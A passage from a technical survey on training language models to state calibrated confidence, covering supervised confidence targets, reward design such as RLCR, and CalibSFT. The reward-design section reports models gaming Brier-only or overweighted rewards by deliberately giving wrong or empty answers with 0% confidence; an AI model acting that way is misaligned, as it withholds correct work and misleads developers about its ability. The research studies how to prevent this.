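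For a question with a success rate of 0.7, the equal mix sets a target of 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. This keeps a gap of 0.5 between them, and the average target is still the success rate (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7). Wang and colleagues prove that the best single confidence for the question is therefore still 0.7 under any strictly proper scoring rule. But the proof doesn't cover how fine-tuning treats confidences written as text. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would give "85%" a probability of 0.7. If it always picked the most probable token, it would say 85% when it should say 70%, which is still overconfident, though much less so than 100%.

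The weights also affect how targets compare across questions. With λ at 0.5 or below, every right answer has a higher target than every wrong one. With λ = 0.75, a right answer to a question with a 10% success rate gets a target of 0.325, which is lower than the 0.675 for a wrong answer to a question with a 90% success rate. With this setting, AUROC after training fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

The comparison used 2,700 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Half the training answers were therefore wrong even on the easiest questions, and the mixed targets no longer averaged to the success rate (in the example above, 0.85 and 0.35 average 0.6). The equal mix still performed better. Wang and colleagues also tried targets based on token probabilities and on another model's marks for each response. Both gave worse Brier scores than the success rate, at 0.24 and 0.32.

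### Using the frequency of each answer

A developer can also set the target for each answer to the frequency with which the model gives it. If the three wrong answers in the example are all the same, that answer gets a target of 0.3 and the right one gets 0.7. Like the equal mix, this method can set different targets for different answers to the same question, but it bases them on the model's own answers instead of the answer key. Its weakness is that a wrong answer gets a target of 1.0 if the model gives it all ten times.

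SaySelf (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses frequencies of this kind in its supervised stage. According to Wang and colleagues, it groups similar responses, keeps only the correct ones, and gives each a confidence target equal to its group's share of the samples. The training data therefore pairs low confidence only with correct answers that the model rarely gives.

In later comparisons, SaySelf has done rather poorly. Li and colleagues retrained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually take several steps to answer. Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.48 to 0.34, but the model was still very overconfident. When Wang and colleagues used SaySelf's type of target for maths, AUROC was only 0.58 and the Brier score was 0.39. However, they grouped whole responses using a strict similarity threshold, and two-thirds of the right answers had targets of 0.5 or lower. Because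 those targets were badly underconfident, this result may not be a good guide to how SaySelf performs on short factual answers.

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) correct the frequencies of a model's answers before turning them into confidence labels. They sample 100 answers to each of a set of questions that the model has not seen in training. A simple program removes differences in punctuation and capitalization and counts how often each answer appears. They then use an answer key to check how often answers at each frequency are right. If answers with a frequency of 0.7 are right only 55% of the time, the method converts 0.7 to 0.55. It does this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. It then converts the corrected probability to one of five labels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and adds the label to the answer.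 The model trains on these labelled answers.

With 20,000 questions, this takes two million sampled answers, but it only has to be done once. After training, the model states its confidence in a single response. The table compares its AUROC with those of the untrained model and a method that samples 20 answers to every new question and groups them by meaning. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and SocialIQA consists of questions about social situations.

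| Test set and model | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, 20 samples | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ministral 8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 64% → 60% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 61% → 53% |
| SocialIQA, Ministral 8B | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 72% → 71% |
| SocialIQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 69% → 65% |

Before training, Llama's answers on SocialIQA were right slightly less often in the highest confidence group (65%) than in the lowest (68%). After training, 83% of the answers it marked "high" or "very high" were right. Hager and colleagues did not calculate expected calibration error (ECE) because the five labels have no obvious numerical values.

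Correcting the frequencies raised Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA from 0.68 to 0.78. This is a little surprising, since a curve that never falls can't reverse the order of any two answers. A likely explanation is that the uncorrected frequencies were bunched together, so too many answers received the same label.

The questions also need to be new to the model. Hager and colleagues tested this with FLAN-T5, an older model whose training data had included the questions. Its stated confidence was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.89. For a similar model that had not seen the questions, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.67 for token probabilities.

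The table also shows that accuracy fell in all four cases. Llama lost eight percentage points on MMLU, though Hager and colleagues call the decrease small. Part of the problem is that a model trained on wrong answers learns to produce them, even if they are labelled "very low confidence". In a test with a smaller model, Hager and colleagues varied the number of wrong answers per question in the training set. With none, AUROC was 0.72 and accuracy was 53%. With three, AUROC rose to 0.76 but accuracy fell to 45%. They recommend using few wrong answers, and their main experiments allowed at most one per question.

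When an answer is wrong, Wang and colleagues train the model only on the confidence statement, not on the reasoning or the answer before it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on maths was 59.3% before this training and 58.5% after.

### Training without a target

The methods so far all give the model a confidence statement to copy. ConfTuner does without one by changing the loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the probability of the target token. If the target is "70", moving probability from "5" to "69" doesn't reduce the loss, because both count as wrong. Li and colleagues designed ConfTuner's loss to take the numbers' values into account.

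The model first answers a question and then reaches the point where it has to state a percentage. At this point it has a probability for each of the tokens from 0 to 100. Let qᵢ be the probability of token i, rescaled so that these 101 probabilities add up to 1. Let N be 100, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The tokenized Brier loss is:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

This is the average Brier penalty that the model would receive if it sampled its percentage from these probabilities. When the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.98 for "99" and 0.0025 for "5", so training moves probability away from "99" and towards the low numbers.

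Suppose the true probability that the answer is right is p. The expected Brier penalty for stating i/N is (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p), as with any stated confidence. Averaged over the tokens, the expected loss is:

Σᵢ qᵢ × (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. The first is a weighted average of squared distances from p, which is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest distance. The model therefore minimizes its loss by giving a probability of 1 to the token nearest p. If p is two-thirds, that token is "67".

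ConfTuner can therefore learn from a single right or wrong outcome per question. In the example of seven right answers out of ten, ordinary fine-tuning on individual correctness could teach the model to always state 100%. The tokenized Brier loss instead steers the model towards "70", which has a lower expected penalty than "100".

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on other questions from the same set. The table shows their ECE.

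| Model | Untrained | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Llama and Ministral became fairly well calibrated on these questions, but Qwen remained badly overconfident. The proof identifies the best possible result but does not guarantee that training will reach it. One obstacle is that the loss pushes each token up or down in proportion to the probability it already has. If a model almost always says "95", "30" has a probability close to zero, so training can barely raise it. Wang and colleagues prove this for reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, and the same algebra applies to ConfTuner's loss. This obstacle may be why Qwen improved so little, though that is a conjecture.

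### Why the examples must include low confidence

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a small study of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, shows how easily this kind of training can fail. Cacioli published a plan before running the experiment, including which results would lead to stopping. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to train only on questions where Gemma's most common answer was right, so that it would not learn wrong answers.

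The training made Gemma's confidence slightly less informative. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, so the plan called for stopping.

The filter caused this by removing the questions Gemma usually got wrong. Gemma had got 48% of the questions right all ten times and 36% wrong all ten times, with few in between, so nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target confidence of 95%. A model can fit such examples almost perfectly by saying "95%" for every question.

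Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back and trained again, and this time AUROC rose to 0.77. That was higher than the 0.70 from a measure based on the model's token probabilities, but lower than the 0.84 from the best classifier trained on its internal activations. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of Gemma on the same answers with the targets shuffled among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.50, so the improvement depended on matching each answer with its own target, not just on practising the format.

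Cacioli calls the result of the second experiment exploratory because the experiment was not part of the registered plan and used one small model and a single training run. The trained model learned only two levels of confidence. It assigned 5% confidence to 494 answers, and 22% of those were right. It assigned 95% to another 498, and 77% of those were right. These two levels separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but both are off by about 17 percentage points.

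Accuracy again fell to 50%. It fell just as far in the first experiment, where all the training answers were right, so learning wrong answers can't be the main reason. Cacioli suggests training the model to repeat its original answer word for word and add only the confidence statement, which would show whether it can learn to state confidence without losing accuracy.

The two-level output probably reflects the training set, where 85% of the questions had a target at one extreme or the other. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with maths questions, where 61% of their mixed targets were exactly 0 or 1. They selected an equal number of examples for each target value, which cut the share of extreme confidence statements from 76% to 14%. ECE fell from 0.16 to 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.82 to 0.80.

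## How can a reward make a model state its true confidence?

Reinforcement learning doesn't need confidence targets, because a proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating its true confidence in whatever answer it gives. But the model also chooses the answer, and rewarding calibration alone can teach it to choose wrong answers.

### Wrong on purpose

Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, −(c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 50%, which gets −0.25 whether or not the answer is right. But if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it gets 0, the highest possible reward. In general, a calibrated answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is either 0 or 1. A model can make p equal 0 much more easily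 than 1, because it is easier to be sure that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, showed that this failure happens in practice. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to answer 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, then continued its training with only the Brier reward. Its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both a perfect 0.

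Their remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one point for a right answer:

reward = o − (c − o)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². For any given answer, the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the best confidence to state is still p. The expected reward for a calibrated answer is then:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer that is more likely to be right therefore always has a higher expected reward. A 60% chance of being right gives an expected reward of 0.36, a 30% chance gives 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer gives 0. The theorem behind RLCR is that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

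The incentive to answer correctly is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.19. With a correctness-only reward, each improvement would add 0.10.

### Which rewards can a model game?

The remedy depends on the relative size of the two terms. The trap returns if a developer doubles the Brier term to emphasize calibration, or replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score.

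| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Expected reward when calibrated | A deliberately wrong answer pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) | 0 < p < 1 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | p² | never |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | p(2p − 1) | 0 < p < 0.5 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 1 + ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0 < p < 0.648 |

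Comparing right and wrong answers at the same stated confidence, c, shows the cause. Under RLCR, a right answer always earns 2c more than a wrong one. With the doubled Brier term, the difference is 4c − 1, so a right answer earns less than a wrong one when c is below 25%. As a model's chance of being right rises from 0% to 25%, its expected reward therefore falls. Above 25% the expected reward rises, but it doesn't return to zero until the chance of being right reaches 50%.

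Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out in July 2026 exactly which rewards are safe. They allow any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, provided that both functions are smooth. A model has nothing to gain from dishonest confidence or deliberate errors if and only if two conditions hold. The first concerns the slopes of the two functions:

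f′(c) / (1 − c) = −g′(c) / c ≥ 0, for every c between 0 and 1

The second is that a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one when the stated confidence is close to zero.

The first condition works like fair odds on a bet. Suppose the model has stated 80% confidence and could state slightly more. The condition requires the extra gain if it is right and the extra loss if it is wrong to be in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8. If its true chance of being right is 80%, the expected gain and loss cancel out (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8), so stating more doesn't help. If its true chance is higher, stating more raises its expected reward. The second condition removes any incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Because f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, a right answer that earns at least as much as a wrong one at zero confidence also does so at every higher confidence.

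A correctness-only reward meets both conditions, but only because its slopes are zero. It gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, but also no reason to state its confidence honestly. If the slopes are not zero, the model maximizes its expected reward only by reporting the true probability.

Damani and colleagues had already shown that a reward combining correctness with the logarithmic score could fail, but only on an artificial task. Their model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and when trained with the logarithmic score, it did so nearly every time. The model trained with RLCR got 34.4% of the predictions right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score still reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

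Tan and colleagues then found reward gaming on real question sets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B, a smaller model, with different rewards on two sets of maths problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and two versions of HotpotQA. The modified version of HotpotQA removes two source paragraphs at random, so the model lacks information it needs to answer some questions. The table shows accuracy after training.

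| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| RLCR | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

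On the modified HotpotQA questions, the doubled Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, since a deliberate error raises the expected reward only where the model would probably be wrong anyway. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy more, which also fits the theory, because it rewards deliberate errors on questions with up to a 65% chance of success.

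The theory does not match the results perfectly. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only 32% of the time, well within the range where the doubled Brier term gives it an incentive to cheat, yet its accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath, it gave up even on the easy problems. So the theory can identify rewards that create this incentive, but it cannot predict whether training will lead a model to act on it. Tan and colleagues leave that question open, while Damani and colleagues suspect that the answer depends on the data and the size of the model.

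Some of this gaming looks reasonable. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which may be the best reply when the necessary paragraph is missing. But under the doubled Brier term, that reply also earns a higher expected reward than attempting a question the model has a 40% chance of getting right, and the developer never chose that cut-off. On DeepMath, the model ended up answering almost no questions.

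Giving the logarithmic score less weight can make it safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which removes the incentive to cheat for all probabilities above 1/203. To remove the remaining incentive, they suggest limiting the stated confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203. With the reduced weight, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all four question sets.

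### The same reward from penalties for wrong answers

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests also leads to RLCR. At a confidence threshold of t, it gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

Now suppose that a program takes the model's stated confidence c and applies this rule at every threshold from 0 to 1. At thresholds below c the answer counts, and at thresholds above c the program records "I don't know". It then averages the scores, giving each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count most. The average score for a right answer is:

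∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

For a wrong answer it is:

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

These are exactly RLCR's payments. The weight 2(1 − t) cancels the denominator that would otherwise make the penalty enormous at high thresholds.

Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form. A developer can choose any non-negative weights for which the average is finite, and can add fixed amounts to the rewards for right and wrong answers, as long as the amount added for right answers is at least as large as the amount added for wrong ones. Penalizing wrong answers and scoring confidence, which seemed to be separate proposals, therefore produce the same family of rewards.

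The choice of weights still matters, because models rarely reach the theoretical optimum. If all thresholds have equal weight, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer at 99% confidence then loses about 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under RLCR. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward under RLCR by the same amount, 0.04. With equal weights, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by only 0.05. Stating the true probability still earns the highest expected reward, but with equal weights, a model that cannot judge its chances exactly loses less by erring on the low side.

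Tan and colleagues constructed a range of such rewards. It runs from the correctness-only reward, through rewards that penalize overconfidence relatively lightly, to RLCR in the middle and the equal-weight reward at the underconfident end. They trained three small models with these rewards and compared average confidence with accuracy. Correctness-only training left the models most overconfident, and overconfidence generally decreased along the range. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses had the wrong format. A developer could use this range to choose whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

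However, the equal-weight reward lowered accuracy on DeepMath. Qwen2.5 3B got 33% of easy problems right, compared with 53% after correctness-only training, and its accuracy on medium and hard problems fell by 17 and 13 percentage points. This cannot be gaming in the same sense, because the reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly. Accuracy possibly fell because the incentive to be right is even weaker than RLCR's when a model is unlikely to be right. A calibrated answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05 here and 0.09 under RLCR.

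### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, both in another third and neither in the rest, so that the model's uncertainty would vary. The model had to reason about the question, answer it, discuss what might be wrong with its answer and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. It produced 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm made those with above-average rewards for that question more likely.

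They also trained the model on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers and tested it on three sets of maths questions. The table compares RLCR with training that rewarded only correct answers, after which they asked the model for its confidence. It also includes a classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
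|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Maths: untrained | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Maths: correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
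| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained for correctness alone almost always gave a confidence between 90% and 100%, whereas the RLCR model gave values across the whole scale.

RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that always stated "62%" would have scored about 0.24. Most of the improvement over correctness-only training therefore came from lowering the model's confidence to a realistic level, and a smaller part came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On maths, the separate classifier was much better than RLCR at distinguishing them (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67), but it requires running a second large model.

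The reward improved calibration far more than the written discussion of uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A cruder reward was much less effective. Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. When they then required the trained model to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31.

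RLCR also worked less well on some other models. OLMo-2 7B reached an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was only 0.58. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, had an ECE of 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after correctness-only training, and its AUROC was also 0.58.

### Training confidence separately

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid deliberate errors without adding a reward for correctness. The model first answers the question. The training software then treats the answer as fixed text, and the model generates only its confidence, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is based on the logarithmic score, and training adjusts only how the model produces the confidence. The answer itself earns no reward, so training does not encourage the model to change it.

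The researchers describe the reward as a betting game, in which higher confidence is a larger bet. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so they replace confidences of 0 and 10 with values just inside that range before calculating the reward. They also rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1 and give −3 for a response in the wrong format. In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions for seven days on one graphics processor.

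Separating the two steps removes the incentive to answer badly, but the same parameters still produce both the answer and the confidence, so training one could accidentally affect the other. This seems not to be a problem in practice. Wang and colleagues applied the method to a Qwen3-8B model already trained on maths for correctness alone. Across eight sets of maths questions, accuracy went from 64.2% to 65.6%, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.81, and ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.17.

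Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. They took their HotpotQA model trained only for correctness and applied a Brier reward to only its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53. The model's confidence roughly matched its overall accuracy but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suggest that correctness-only training may leave a model's outputs too similar for further reinforcement learning to work well. The two experiments differ in subject, model and scoring rule, so they don't show whether separate training is worse than RLCR. On Wang and colleagues' maths questions, the two methods had nearly the same AUROC.

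A model can also state its confidence before it answers, as in CoCA, the method in *Confidence Before Answering* (2026). CALIBER (2026) calibrates confidence both before and after the model reasons. When the early confidence is low, software could send the question to a stronger model before the first one has generated thousands of tokens.

The order of the answer and the confidence also changes what the number means. Before the model has settled on an answer, the best confidence to state is its average chance of success on the question, which cannot reflect a mistake it makes later. Confidence stated after the answer can be higher for good attempts than for bad ones.

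A model that states its confidence before answering can also exploit a badly designed reward by deliberately making its prediction come true. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score alone and the model has stated 20%. A wrong answer then gets −0.04 and a right one −0.64, so the model gets a higher reward for answering wrongly. RLCR's reward avoids this problem because a right answer gets more than a wrong one at any stated confidence above zero (0.36 versus −0.04 in this case).

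Wang and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B with CoCA and got an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.20 on maths, slightly worse than RLCR on both measures. However, the instructions they list for this format put the answer before the confidence, so their scores may be little evidence of how well the confidence-first order works.

### Why confidence gets stuck

A reward can favour honest confidence and still fail to produce it, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model generates, and models rarely express low confidence before this training. If "30%" appears in one of every hundred responses and the model generates eight responses to each question, only about 8% of questions will have a response containing "30%".

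Wang and colleagues show how this slows learning. At the point where the model states its confidence, let πᵢ be the probability that it states the value i. Let uᵢ be the expected reward for that value and J the average expected reward over all values. The model has an internal score for each value, and training changes that score in proportion to its gradient:

gradient for value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

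For a rare value, πᵢ is close to zero, so the gradient is small however good the value is. For a value that the model states almost every time, the gradient is also small, because uᵢ makes up almost all of the average J and uᵢ − J is therefore close to zero. If the model puts 99% of its probability on one value, the sizes of all the gradients add up to at most 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states "95%" with probability 0.99 and "30%" with probability 0.01. The expected Brier penalties are 0.63 and 0.21, so "30%" is far better, but the gradient toward it is only about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. The limit of 0.02 applies to the plain form of the algorithm. Many versions rescale the rewards within each group of responses, which changes the size of the updates.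 This cannot help when the better value never appears in the group.

A model that states only a narrow range of confidence levels incurs a higher expected Brier penalty when an answer's chance of being right falls outside that range. For example, if the model never states less than 80% and an answer has a 30% chance of being right, its expected penalty is at least (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25 higher than if it had stated 30%.

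Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO. DCPO, also from 2026, penalizes the gap between stated confidence and a smoothed estimate of accuracy. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On average, the eight responses to a question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence values. The models had mostly switched from one set of frequently used numbers to another that better matched their average accuracy.

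This decline in AUROC seems to contradict the results on the test questions, where RLCR raised it from 0.72 to 0.82. The selection of training questions may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' training procedure discarded questions that the model got right in all eight responses or wrong in all eight, and these two groups are the easiest to tell apart. On the remaining questions, the model had to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is harder.

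Even on the test questions, the RLCR model's confidence varied too little with difficulty. The model got 91% of MATH-500 problems right and 52% of MinervaMath problems, a difference of 39 percentage points, but its average confidence differed by only about 10 points. On the maths sets, three values made up 68% of the confidence levels it stated. For Rewarding Doubt, which allowed only 11 values in its original form, three values made up 92%.

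### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It teaches the model to state a wide range of confidences, roughly where each is appropriate, so that reinforcement learning has varied confidences to reward. The training target is their equal mix of success rate and correctness, with the same number of examples for each target value.

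Qwen3-8B answered each of 36,915 maths questions 50 times, producing about 1.8 million responses. After filtering out unfinished and badly formatted ones, Wang and colleagues chose 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. They fine-tuned the model on these 34,900 examples, a step called CalibSFT, then ran the reinforcement learning methods with their rewards unchanged. For Rewarding Doubt, they placed CalibSFT between the correctness-only training and the confidence training. The table gives averages over eight sets of maths questions, from school problems to competition papers.

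| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
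| CoCA | 63.6% | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| CalibSFT, then CoCA | 65.1% | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

CalibSFT raised the average AUROC of each of four methods by at least four points, without lowering accuracy. The gain was larger for C3RL, a fifth method with a coarser scale of 0 to 9, whose average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.80. When Wang and colleagues repeated the RLCR and DCPO experiments with three random seeds, the improvements were much larger than the variation between runs.

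The range of stated values widened as intended. The three most common values made up 21% of the RLCR model's statements, down from 68%. Its confidence also followed difficulty more closely, as the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the eight question sets rose from 0.62 to 0.95. On MinervaMath, where the models had been badly overconfident, CalibSFT reduced DCPO's ECE from 0.29 to 0.09.

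Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 29 of the 40 combinations of method and question set and rose in the other 11. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Rewarding Doubt's ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.15, even though its Brier score improved.

The benefit of CalibSFT also depends on how finely the model can express its confidence. With RLCR and three labels (low, medium and high), CalibSFT reduced ECE from 0.18 to 0.16. With whole-number percentages, it reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09. CalibSFT also lowered ECE on MinervaMath from 0.30 to 0.13 for a second model, Gemma4-E2B.

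These results show that the extra stage helps, but it is less clear why. CalibSFT teaches the model which answers deserve low confidence as well as widening the range, and on its own it brings AUROC to 0.80. Wang and colleagues compared balanced with unbalanced training examples, but they measured those models before reinforcement learning, when the unbalanced version had a slightly higher AUROC. A comparison after reinforcement learning would better test whether the wider range is responsible.

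Damani and colleagues obtained a similar gain in another way. Before training their model with RLCR on maths, they fine-tuned it on 500 examples of its own solutions, each with a discussion of possible errors written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The discussions contained no confidence scores. Adding this stage raised AUROC after RLCR from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08. Better examples of how to check an answer may help as much as practice in stating a wider range of numbers.

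## How can a long answer carry confidence claim by claim?

A biography or a medical summary makes many claims, and some are usually much more doubtful than others. A single percentage at the end can't show which ones, and its meaning is ambiguous. Suppose a paragraph makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 35%, but on average nine of them will be, so a model could honestly state either "35%" or "90%".

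Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, also note that a score of 80% could mean either an 80% chance that the answer is entirely correct or certainty that it is 80% correct. They resolve this by estimating a probability for each level of correctness, either by having the model mark its own answer several times or by comparing the answer with others it gives to the same question. However, a reader who learns that an answer is probably 80% correct still doesn't know which parts to distrust.

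### Judging a text by its reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) approaches the problem from the reader's side. In its set-up, a user asks a model to write about a subject and gets a text z. Later the user faces a related question x, whose true answer is y. Having read the text, the user makes a forecast f(x, z), which gives a probability to every possible answer. For example, a doctor might read a model's clinical note and then put 80% on one diagnosis and 20% on another.

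The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the version that Band and colleagues use for testing, this means:

P(the reader's top answer is right | the reader gives it probability β) = β, for every β between 0 and 1

This is the usual definition of calibration, with the reader's probability in place of the model's. Nobody has to divide the text into claims or decide what probability "I believe" expresses, because the reader has already turned the wording into numbers. For a reply with only one claim, this reduces to the definition Mielke and colleagues gave for chatbots. The definition also makes calibration depend on the reader. If one person takes "I believe" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same text can be calibrated for the first and not for the second.

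Calibrated forecasts have some practical value in theory. Band and colleagues consider a reader who can either act on the top answer or hold off and take a fixed loss. If the forecasts are calibrated, this reader can choose as if the probabilities were correct, and can correctly predict the average loss from choosing that way.

Since calibration alone would not make a text informative, Band and colleagues train the model with a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer:

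reward = log f(x, z)_y

One of the paper's test questions is what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (the silencer). A model trained only to be accurate wrote that he invented the Maxim machine gun. The paper's own model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to "the machine gun". A reader who took these numbers literally would give the silencer 25%, for a reward of ln(0.25), or about −1.4. A reader of the first model's paragraph would give the silencer no chance. The training software replaces very small probabilities with 0.0001, so the reward in that case is −9.2 rather than minus infinity.

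Here the logarithmic score doesn't encourage the deliberate errors that Tan and colleagues found, because the reward depends on the probability of the true answer, no matter which answers the text names. Dismissing a wrong answer earns no reward unless the text also points the reader towards the right one.

### From eight paragraphs to one

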